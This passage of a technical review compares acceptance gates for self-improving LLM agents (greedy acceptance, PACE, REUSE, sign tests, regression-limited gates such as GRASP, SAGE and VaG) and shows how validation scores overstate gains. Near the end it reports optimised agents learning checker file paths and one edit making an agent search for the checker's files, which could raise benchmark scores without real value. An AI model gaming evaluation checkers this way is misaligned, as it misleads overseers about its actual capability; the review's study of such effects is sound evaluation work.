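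Greedy's many false acceptances did less damage than one might expect. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 points on average, the 1.5B model lost 3.1, and the 3B model lost nothing, even though every change it accepted counted as false. An edit that leaves audit accuracy unchanged counts as false, so every accepted edit can be false without doing any harm. Even the 0.5B model's loss isn't clearly different from zero, given a standard deviation of 3.0 points over three runs.

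The audit labels are also noisy. If two prompts give different results on 15% of cases, their measured difference on 120 cases has a standard error of 3.5 points. The audit would then label more than a quarter of true two-point improvements as false. The noise matters less in the planted runs, where the real improvement was unmistakable.

Shawn found much the same on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With no planted improvement, greedy acceptance kept 12 to 16 edits per run, 67 to 93% of them false, and lost 1 to 3 points, while PACE accepted no edits.

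Random variation between runs explains most of this behaviour. When Shawn used the ordinary GSM8K prompt without sampling noise, greedy acceptance kept almost nothing. The loop must also have rescored the incumbent during the run. If it had kept the old score, each accepted edit would have had to raise that score by at least one case, so 21 acceptances would have raised it by at least 21 cases out of 40. Rescoring removes any advantage the incumbent gained by chance, so the next candidate that scores well by chance can replace it.

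### Two hundred rounds on a large suite

Sun and colleagues used much larger suites and tested a conventional machine-learning pipeline rather than an LLM agent. The pipeline predicts from map data whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes per round, each affecting at most two of the pipeline's settings, such as the type of model or the choice of input features. Every run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 cases. Each rule had 30 runs at each size. An acceptance counted as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate cases, which makes these labels much more precise than Shawn's.

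In the table, best-of-K is greedy acceptance applied to the highest-scoring candidate in each round. "5% per candidate" is a paired test that Sun and colleagues call PACE-style, although it uses a fixed number of cases and no betting. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% among all 1,600 possible tests in a run.

| Rule | False acceptances in 30 runs, 2,000 cases | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False acceptances in 30 runs, 10,000 cases | Final gain, 10,000 cases |
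|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-of-K | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| 5% per candidate | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

Best-of-K's 75 false acceptances barely affected its final performance. Each run had about 13 acceptances, two or three of them false, and the most damaging one in all 30 runs lowered performance by 0.89 points. The simple 5% test made only four false acceptances, even though it does not correct for repeated testing or reuse of the cases. REUSE, which has a stronger guarantee, made none.

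The average gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points are nearly equal, but REUSE's gains varied more between runs. At 2,000 cases, best-of-K runs gained between 5.45 and 7.37 points, while REUSE runs gained between 4.80 and 10.80. Four REUSE runs gained about 10 points, and the other 26 averaged 6.5. When runs were paired by evaluation cases, best-of-K did better in 14 pairs, REUSE did better in 13, and three were tied. The average difference has a standard error of 0.25 points, so the data can't rule out an advantage of about half a point for either rule.

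REUSE also benefited from screening its drafts on 20,000 development cases before submitting them to the evaluation set. The other rules' proposers saw development scores too, but their gates used only the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 cases, compared with 3.2 for the main version. Much of REUSE's lead over the Bonferroni rule probably comes from testing fewer, better candidates.

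In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the test itself. They cut the development set to 500 cases and loosened the screening, so that worse drafts reached the evaluation set of 10,000 cases. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that brought no true gain and made no false acceptances among 47. A version that accepted every submitted draft without testing it made six false acceptances, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The two versions again ended with similar performance.

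REUSE's error control didn't depend on exactly how it divided its error budget. Across 11 divisions, with ten runs each at 2,000 cases, none of its 317 acceptances was false. Average final gains ranged from 6.38 to 7.23 points. The default division had the lowest average, but differences this small are hard to separate from variation between runs.

### Small suites, with every candidate checked

Hu and Tang used 16 to 256 selection cases, which is closer to what many teams have. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for GSM8K and two classification tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types. Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

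The exploratory "oracle" runs measured the quality of all the proposer's rewrites, including those the gate rejected, by scoring each one on 600 held-out cases. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the starting sentence. Most later rewrites lowered the score, with average effects between −0.2 and −13.5 points depending on the model and task. A stronger proposer made little difference. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote instructions for the 1.5B model on TREC, only 9% of its later rewrites helped.

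Hu and Tang used these candidates to compare the rules one decision at a time, drawing fresh cases for each decision. With 16 cases, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. PACE raised it by 0.02, mostly by accepting almost nothing. The pilot gate, the best practical rule, raised it by 0.28, while always choosing correctly would have raised it by 1.40. The pilot gate uses an earlier run to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, and accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive. With 128 cases, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points per decision, PACE 0.43 and the pilot gate 0.66, so stricter rules offered little improvement over greedy acceptance.

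These results come from isolated decisions, and a loop reuses its cases. Hu and Tang therefore ran a pre-registered study, fixing the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. Each loop had 20 rounds with four candidates per round. The proposer learned from a separate pool of 256 cases, so the size of the selection set changed only the evaluation. There were eight runs for each rule and size in each of four settings. The results for greedy acceptance were:

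| Setting | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 cases | Same, 256 cases | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With a selection set of 16 cases, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the score in the 16-case loops rose by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. A larger selection set clearly improved the final agent on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and on Banking77 greedy acceptance did not improve the agent at any set size.

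None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs at 16 cases. Averaged over the four settings, the pilot gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher. Another rule, which picked a winner on half the cases and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half, ended 1.6 points lower. Neither average difference is statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point benefit from the pilot gate, so it could have missed a smaller one.

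On TREC, a one-sided sign test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. The test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful, but it also rejected most of the real improvements. Greedy acceptance accepted 69 changes, 19 of them harmful. With 64 cases, the results favored greedy acceptance less consistently. On GSM8K, the sign test gained 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1, although both figures are uncertain.

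A setup that accepts more harmful changes can still produce better agents. With 256 cases, greedy acceptance accepted 49 harmful changes in 32 runs, compared with 19 with 16 cases, yet its final agents were much better on TREC. It could detect small gains with the larger suite, so it accepted 150 changes in all, and most of the harmful ones were small too. Only 17 of the 49 lowered the score by at least 1.8 points, compared with 13 of the 19 on the smaller suite.

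The pre-registered runs didn't include PACE. The closest evidence comes from three exploratory runs of a similar betting test that adjusted its bet sizes. On TREC with the 1.5B model, it accepted nothing with 16 cases. With 64 cases it gained 16.0 points, slightly less than greedy acceptance's 17.8, but its final selection score was only 0.3 points above held-out accuracy, compared with 7.4 for greedy. Three runs are too few to show whether this trade-off is typical.

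### How much GEPA and MIPROv2 overstate their gains

Hu and Tang also tested two published optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with five runs per condition. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. Each optimiser used either 16 or 256 validation cases, and they measured the true gain on the same 600 held-out cases. The GEPA figures here come from runs with a budget of 2,250 evaluations, and MIPROv2 had 24 trials.

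| Optimiser and task | Validation cases | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
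| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

These figures show that a team shouldn't treat the validation score as a measure of progress, especially when the agent already works well. When GEPA started from a strong program and had 16 validation cases, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. The figures don't undermine the gains that GEPA's developers published, which come from separate test sets.

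The larger validation set made GEPA's reports much more accurate but didn't improve its results, because scoring each candidate on 256 cases used up the budget. GEPA's pool held only nine programs, compared with 91 when the set had 16 cases. MIPROv2 got the same number of trials and nearly the same pool of instructions at both sizes, so it needed 16 times as many evaluations with the larger set. The larger set doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC. With 16 cases, scores were so coarse that six to nine candidates tied for first place in three of the ten runs. In those runs, MIPROv2 kept the first of the tied candidates, which was the original program.

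Hu and Tang also restarted their own greedy loop from a competent instruction, using Qwen3.5-4B as both proposer and solver. With 16 cases, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 cases, the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these eight runs after seeing the results of the others, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

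### Auditing the reported gain

A small audit set can correct much of the overstatement. Across 151 runs with 16 selection cases, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Hu and Tang then scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 cases not used in selection. The difference between those two scores had no average bias and an error of 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates.

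An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2, so one audit of this size is often not enough to determine whether a particular agent has improved. With 128 audit cases the error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred cases. The audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. With 256 selection cases, the loop's own report had an error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-case audit, but it was still 1.8 points too high on average.

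A team could skip collecting audit cases and instead shrink each reported gain by the amount the selection model predicts. This correction nearly removed the average bias with 16 cases but left an error of 10.7 points. It was too strong on TREC, where the early improvements were real and large, and too weak on the other tasks.

### Why the results seem to disagree

None of the three studies shows that testing candidates reliably raises average final performance over greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang looked for such a rise and didn't find it. Shawn and Sun et al. both show that testing sharply reduces the number of false acceptances, but a rule that makes many false acceptances can still reach the same final performance if each one does little damage.

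Strict tests blocked so much improvement in Hu and Tang's experiments because the suite was small. If two versions give different results on 15% of cases, they differ on only two or three cases out of 16. The sign test needs at least five fixes and PACE needs eight, so neither can accept such a candidate, however good it is. On 2,000 cases, the versions would differ on about 300, and a test at the 5% level could accept a measured gain of about 1.4 points. Shawn's 40 cases are also too few to detect small gains, but the planted improvement was very large and there were few others to find. The improvements available on TREC were a series of smaller ones, which a strict gate could not accept on a small suite.

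The studies also differ in how they handle an incumbent that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once and stored the result, so a lucky incumbent stayed hard to beat. With 16 cases, their greedy loops accepted only about two changes per run, which left few mistakes for a stricter rule to prevent. In Shawn's noisy runs, the incumbent lost its lucky score and greedy acceptance kept replacing it. The case for a statistical gate is therefore stronger when a loop reruns its incumbent and gets different results each time, even if the main benefit is that people have fewer pointless changes to review.

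All three studies found that greedy acceptance keeps a substantial share of changes that bring no true gain. The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Hu and Tang also found that scores on reused cases overstate progress, and that larger suites reduce the problem. None of the experiments involved long tasks in which an agent uses tools over many steps, so the size of these effects for working agents remains unknown. Shawn edited short prompts for question-answering tasks, as did Hu and Tang, and Sun and colleagues tuned a classifier.

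## Experiments with case-by-case regression checks

An edit that fixes 40 cases and breaks 20 that used to work passes both greedy acceptance and the sign test. Some gates therefore limit regressions directly. The problem is older than LLM agents, and researchers first measured it when they replaced one trained model with another.

### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied "negative flips", which are images that an old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. It compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images and correct about as many errors. Even replacing the much weaker AlexNet with ResNet-152 caused negative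 flips on 3%.

Accuracy and negative flips can be controlled separately. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed between 30% and 31%.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues found negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, across GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that changing only the random seed caused negative flips in at least 1.55% of cases, and that the share of negative flips could exceed the gain in accuracy.

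These papers divide the number of regressions by the total number of cases, while most work on agents divides it by the number of cases the incumbent solved. Candidate A's six regressions are 6% of all cases and 7.5% of those the incumbent solved.

### One candidate per round

Zhang's AgentDevel keeps a single line of versions and tests one candidate per round. After the agent has run on the training set, a language model critic reads the traces, the grading criteria and the results of any automatic checks, but it can't see the agent's prompt or code. It describes symptoms, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument, and doesn't guess at causes or suggest repairs. The loop then writes and runs scripts that count the symptoms, find what tends to trigger them and pick out typical failures. It uses the resulting report to draft the candidate and states which symptoms the candidate should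 fix.

The gate treats regressions as the main risk and also checks whether the fixes match the stated symptoms. Zhang sets no fixed thresholds, so another team couldn't reproduce the decisions exactly. The table compares six of the 11 decisions on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, with those that two simpler rules would have made.

| Round | Fixes | Regressions | AgentDevel | Greedy acceptance | Sign test at 5% |
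|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | reject | accept | reject |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | reject | reject | reject |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | reject | reject | reject |

AgentDevel's decision differs from greedy acceptance's only in round 3 of the 11 rounds. The sign test would also have rejected that round's candidate, though narrowly (p = 0.06). In the last few rounds, AgentDevel is more lenient than the sign test because it accepts small gains that could easily be luck.

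Zhang also ran the loop without the gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Total regressions rose from 18 to 95, while the final test score was 35.0% without the gate and 34.2% with it. That difference is too small to matter, since the full system scored 35.5% on the same benchmark in Zhang's main results. The gate seems to have prevented most regressions with little or no loss of accuracy.

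The counts need some caution, however, because they don't match the final training scores. Fixes exceeded regressions by 196 with the gate and by 135 without it, so the gated agent should have finished ahead on the training set, but it scored 78.5% against the ungated agent's 81.0%. Variation between repeated runs might explain this, but Zhang doesn't report how much scores varied.

Giving the critic access to the agent's prompt and code raised the training score to 83.5% but lowered the test score to 32.5%, and the regression rate rose from 3.1% to 6.7%. Zhang attributes this to overfitting. A critic with this access can steer the loop towards edits that suit the training cases.

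### A small probe with a hard limit

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests edits on a small sample instead of the whole suite. The agent has a library of at most ten skills. After each batch of 48 training tasks, a model groups the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The gate tests every edit on a probe of 36 earlier tasks, 18 that the agent had failed and 18 that it had passed.

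The gate first reruns the current library on the probe, because some results will change without any edit. It counts how many of the failed tasks now pass (F₀) and how many of the passed tasks now fail (R₀). It then gets the same two counts, F and R, for each edit and accepts the best edit that meets both conditions:

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose that on the rerun, the current library passes two of the 18 tasks that had failed and fails one of the 18 that had passed. An edit that passes seven of the previously failed tasks and fails one of the previously passed tasks has a net gain of five over the current library, so the gate can accept it. An edit that passes ten and fails two has a net gain of seven, but the gate rejects it because two failures among the previously passed tasks exceed the limit.

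If the agent still fails any previously passed tasks with the winning edit, the model that wrote the edit receives the traces of those failures and drafts a narrower version, perhaps with a stricter trigger or an exception. The narrower version replaces the original only if it scores higher within the same limit. Edits that exceed the limit are not revised in this way.

Moll and colleagues tested the method mainly on MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with a simulated server of patient records. The method raised gpt-oss-120b's test accuracy from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the best of five rival methods reached 67.8%. They then removed parts of the gate.

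| Version | Test accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 88.8 ± 5.8 |
| Net gain required, no limit on regressions | 81.8 ± 1.8 |
| Gate counts only fixes | 80.2 ± 13.7 |
| Probe run, but the skill writer picks the edit without its scores | 70.8 ± 14.0 |
| No gate, four proposals | 63.5 ± 3.9 |
| No gate, one proposal | 40.1 ± 11.3 |

Most of the gate's benefit comes from testing edits at all. When the rule already requires a net gain, the hard limit on regressions adds only about seven points here, and that estimate is uncertain because each variant had just three runs.

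A gate's benefit also depends on the quality of the edits it filters. When Moll and colleagues added the same gate to the five rival methods, all five improved on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on unfamiliar types. The rivals mostly accumulate notes or rules, and Moll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their own library, which is small and can have items changed or removed. Outside medicine, the full method gained 28 points on household tasks in ALFWorld and 21 on the simulated shop WebShop, but only one point on open-ended operating-system tasks.

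A small probe can miss regressions. Candidate A breaks six of the 80 cases that the incumbent solves. If the probe contains 18 of those 80 cases, drawn at random, it has a 20% chance of including none of the six. A would then appear to fix cases without breaking any.

### Weighting regressions

*SAGE* replaces the greedy gate in SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a single skill file, with one that uses the whole validation set and weights regressions more heavily than fixes. The rest of SkillOpt is unchanged. An edit must meet three conditions to pass.

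First, its weighted gain must be positive:

weighted gain = fixes − λ × regressions

λ is the weight on a regression. When λ is 2, one regression cancels two fixes, so an edit with 40 fixes and 20 regressions has a weighted gain of zero and the gate rejects it.

Second, the gain must be larger than chance would plausibly produce. If λ is 2, an edit breaks even when two thirds of the cases it changes are fixes. The gate therefore replaces the fair coin of the ordinary sign test with a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. In general:

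p = P(Bin(M, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ fixes), where M = fixes + regressions

Third, the edit must not break more than a set share of the cases that the incumbent solves. With a cap of 5%, candidate A fails because it breaks 7.5% of them.

| λ | A's weighted gain | B's weighted gain | B's p-value | Fixes needed at the 5% level, with no regressions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | 8 | 0.039 | 8 |
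| 3 | −9 | 8 | 0.10 | 11 |

A fails in every row. At λ = 1 its gain is positive, but its p-value is 0.30. B passes at λ = 1 and λ = 2 but fails at λ = 3, even though it broke nothing, because eight fixes are too few to rule out a true rate of one regression for every three fixes. A team that sets a high λ also needs a larger suite, or the gate will reject nearly every modest improvement.

*SAGE* compares this gate with SkillOpt's greedy one on five benchmarks and four models, with the same number of proposed edits. The regression rate is the share of already solved cases that an accepted edit breaks. These are averages over the four models:

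| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveMath (advanced maths) | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 74.5 |

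The regression rate fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and was unchanged in the other. The final score rose in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing cases one by one without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

Fewer regressions can't explain all of the improvement. GLM-5.2 had the same regression rate on SearchQA with both gates, 2.4%, yet its final score rose from 77.2 to 85.6. On SpreadsheetBench, eliminating a 17% regression rate raised the score by only 2.6 points. The paper also doesn't give the number of accepted edits, which matters because a gate that accepts almost nothing will have a regression rate near zero. It also omits the starting scores, the values of λ and the other settings, the size of the validation sets, and the number of runs used for each score.

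These results contrast with those of Hu and Tang, whose loops produced worse agents on TREC with a sign test on 16 cases than with greedy acceptance. One possible reason is that greedy acceptance did more damage in the *SAGE* experiments, where it let through edits that broke over a third of the solved cases on two benchmarks. Another could be the larger validation sets in *SAGE*. Like the plain sign test, this gate limits the error for each comparison but not over a whole run.

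### Skills that pass alone but conflict together

Two skills that are harmless separately can cause failures together. For example, one might tell the agent to save its results in the working directory, and another might tell it to empty that directory before finishing. A gate that tests each skill separately against the same older version would accept both.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a gate called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper (VaG) that tests for such conflicts. Their agent writes new skills after each round of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Each skill first goes through three checks on its own:

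1. A program confirms that the skill has the required format.
2. The agent attempts 14 held-back tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall.
3. A language model reads the skill for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

VaG then tests the surviving skills together. Up to 15 candidates per round can form as many as 32,768 combinations, too many to try, so VaG starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that most improves joint performance on the 14 tasks, stopping when no remaining skill helps. This method would miss two skills that help only as a pair.

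Without a gate, accuracy on the 50 tasks that supplied the skills rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% by the fifth as the pool grew to 179 skills. With VaG, accuracy rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. Shang and colleagues then removed one check at a time.

| Version after five rounds | Accuracy | Skills in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full VaG | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
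| No semantic check | 68% | 40 |
| No joint test | 64% | 58 |
| No replay on held-back tasks | 62% | 45 |

The joint test and the replay appear to matter most, but each of the 50 tasks counts for two percentage points, so the ranking depends on only a few tasks. The eight-point loss without the joint test could come from conflicts between skills or from the longer prompt that 58 skills produce. The final skills raised accuracy from 32% to 44% on 25 tasks that neither the skill writer nor the gate had used, and this result is a better guide to their value than the 72%.

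When Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from the ungated pool after the fifth round, accuracy rose by only about two points. The agent had written later skills with the harmful ones in its context, so some of the bad advice survived in them. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving Git conflicts led to two more, for merging and rebasing, which kept causing failures after the original was removed. Removing the eight skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the third round.

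Deleting individual skills cannot reverse this damage, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible, but restoring an earlier pool can. A team that had saved the complete pool from the third round could return to 62%, though it would lose everything learned since.

Testing each merged version against the incumbent would also catch many conflicts between edits. Self-Harness skips this test when it combines edits that passed separately. The test would still miss losses too small to detect at each step, as in the HarnessX run where the sixth edit in a series brought a sudden drop.

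### Reading the edit instead of testing it

SkillPivot, the system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026), uses a gate that runs no tests. It finds the step at which a failed run went wrong, has a stronger model continue from that step, and writes a skill edit based on the difference between the two endings. A language model then compares the old and new skill texts and gives one score for whether the useful old rules remain and another for whether the new rule is general. SkillPivot accepts the edit if both scores are at least 0.5 out of 1.

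Reading an edit costs far less than running the agent, and it needs no test cases. A reader can also notice that the edit has deleted a rule for a rare situation that the test suite doesn't cover. But reading can't measure how the agent will behave with the new text.

Feng and colleagues evaluated the skills on six groups of 238 questions each from ToolQA, a benchmark in which the agent needs tools to find answers. Average accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.4% over six rounds of updates. The fourth round left the average almost unchanged, at 57.4%, but accuracy on one group fell from 58.4% to 54.5%, a loss of about nine questions. In the fifth round, the average rose but another group lost three points. Accuracy on these groups typically varied by about one point or less between repeated evaluations, so the losses are probably real. The reviewer had approved the updates, but a test run on those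 questions would have revealed the losses.

Skipping the review gave slightly higher accuracy in some groups. Feng and colleagues argue that the review is valuable because it keeps unreliable rules from building up over many rounds. That is plausible, but a reviewer that lets through a four-point loss on one kind of question is a weak safeguard against regressions. The review makes more sense as an addition to a test run, which is how VaG uses its semantic check.

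### Flaky cases

A case is flaky if its result changes between identical runs. Flaky cases are a particular problem for gates that limit regressions, because a chance failure looks the same as one caused by the edit.

Suppose an incumbent agent has passed 80 cases, and each has a 2% chance of failing on any later run. If the team reruns the same agent without edits, there is an 80% chance that at least one case will fail, and a gate that forbids any regression would then reject the unchanged agent. If each case gets two attempts and needs only one pass, as in HarnessX, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 3%. But the second attempt also hides some real regressions. A case whose pass rate falls from 98% to 70% will still pass at least one of two attempts 91% of the time.

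Rerunning the incumbent, as Moll and colleagues do, gives a fairer comparison because both versions face the same risk of random failure, but it doesn't remove the noise. If each of the 18 previously passed tasks in their probe had a 5% chance of failing at random, a harmless edit would exceed the limit about a third of the time. Repeating each task several times would reduce these errors, but the probe already accounts for 411 of the 534 model calls in each batch.

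The replay in VaG has the same weakness. A skill that has no effect fails the check whenever the run with the skill happens to go worse than the run without it. More repetition would take a lot of compute there too, since a single attempt at a task used roughly 0.8 million tokens. Testing one skill once on 14 tasks therefore takes about 11 million tokens.

Weighting regressions makes the score more sensitive to noise. If flaky cases add three false fixes and three false regressions, the unweighted total doesn't change, but with λ at 2 the weighted gain falls by three. A team can reduce this problem by running the incumbent several times before the search begins to find the cases whose results vary. Removing those cases would be risky, because they may be the ones in which the agent is least reliable. It is safer to score them by their pass rate over several runs and apply the strict limit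 only to cases that the incumbent passes every time.

### Refused trades and growing suites

A strict limit also rejects edits that would help on balance. The candidate that AgentDevel rejected in round 3 would have solved 14 more cases than the incumbent. That loss may have been temporary, because the next candidate had 25 fixes and only three regressions. A loop that can narrow a rejected edit and retry it loses less than one that discards it. Moll and colleagues could test this directly by extending their revision step to edits that exceed the limit.

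A single weight for all regressions can't capture whether a refused trade was a good one, because that depends on what the cases involve. A team would need separate weights or limits for refunds and for date formats, for example.

The limit also becomes harder to meet as the agent improves. Each accepted fix adds a case that later edits must not break, and many teams add a new case after every failure in production. With the 2% failure rate above, an unchanged agent that has passed 400 cases would fail at least one of them on almost every rerun. Setting the limit as a share of solved cases avoids this, but the number of regressions allowed then grows with the suite. A 5% cap allows four regressions among 80 solved cases and 50 among 1,000.

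Drawing a small probe from the suite keeps the compute needed for each test constant, but makes rare regressions easier to miss. A team could use the probe during the search and run the full suite only before a release. The team also has to retire cases whose expected answers are out of date. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, an agent that correctly refuses a return after 45 days will fail an old case that requires accepting it. That failure will count as a regression, and a gate that forbids regressions will block the edit the shop needs.

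## Tests of whether accepted changes carry over to new tasks

A change can pass its gate, improve results on a fresh sample of cases, and still do nothing for most users. Suppose a support agent serves 40 customers equally, and its suite has 400 cases from ten of them. An edit that records how those ten customers want their invoices laid out fixes 40 cases, a gain of 10 points. The edit would gain about 10 points again on 400 new cases from the same ten customers, so the result isn't luck. But it gains nothing for the other 30 customers, so the average gain across all 40 is only 2.5 points.

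The number of customers matters here, because more cases from the same ten would only measure the 10 points more precisely. If an edit's true gain varies between customers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gain estimated from ten random customers has a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many cases each one supplies.

Hu and Tang's held-out cases were fresh samples of the same task, so the overstatement they measured came from luck. To find out whether a suite is too narrow, a team has to test on something the suite left out, such as new topics, later tasks or a different model. The agent's tools can also change, and *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents while their set of tools, skills or fellow agents expands in stages. It reports that the expansion itself causes forgetting.

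### New tasks from the same benchmark

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested three agent optimisers in two rounds. In the first round, each optimiser had 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The resulting agents then attempted those 12 tasks plus ten more hard ones with longer time limits. In the second round, each optimiser had another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

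GEPA could change only the prompt. Meta Harness uses a coding agent to rewrite the harness code. RELAI-VCL can change prompts, tools and code, and rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had solved. RELAI.ai, the company that makes RELAI-VCL, produced the study. Each final score is based on two attempts per task, and the counts for the new tasks are calculated from the paper's percentages.

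| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | Ten new tasks alone, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unoptimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 attempts | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 7 of 20 | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 14 of 20 | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 13 of 20 | 77.3% |

GEPA's agent gained two passes on the tasks used for optimisation and lost three on the new ones. Its prompt had grown from five lines to 103, including lessons for three named tasks. One lesson gave the exact path where a checker looks for a file. Lessons like that are no use on other tasks, and the extra text may distract the agent. But the evidence that optimisation hurt performance on new tasks is weak. Over all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent passed 24 attempts and the unoptimised agent passed 25. On the new tasks alone, the difference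 is 15 points, with a standard error of about 15. GEPA recovered to 72.7% in the second round, but by then it was also optimising on the new tasks, so the recovery isn't evidence of transfer.

Meta Harness's first edit made the agent better at noticing when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls. Both skills are useful in any terminal task, which may be why this agent did best on the new tasks. In the second round, every candidate scored below the existing agent, yet one replaced it and the score fell. A gate that compared candidates with the existing agent would have kept it.

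The paper links RELAI-VCL's strong results to its ban on regressions. The experiment can't isolate that cause, since the three optimisers also differ in what they may edit, and Meta Harness did just as well on the new tasks without a ban. New tasks from the same benchmark are also a fairly easy test. One of RELAI-VCL's edits makes the agent look for the checker's files before it finishes. If this raises scores, it could do so throughout Terminal-Bench without being of any use to a customer.

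A second study on this benchmark found no average gain on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version with the same number of tasks. They searched for better harnesses on 45 tasks, picked one using ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34. On those 34, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. With ten rounds of search instead of five, Opus scored 63.0%.

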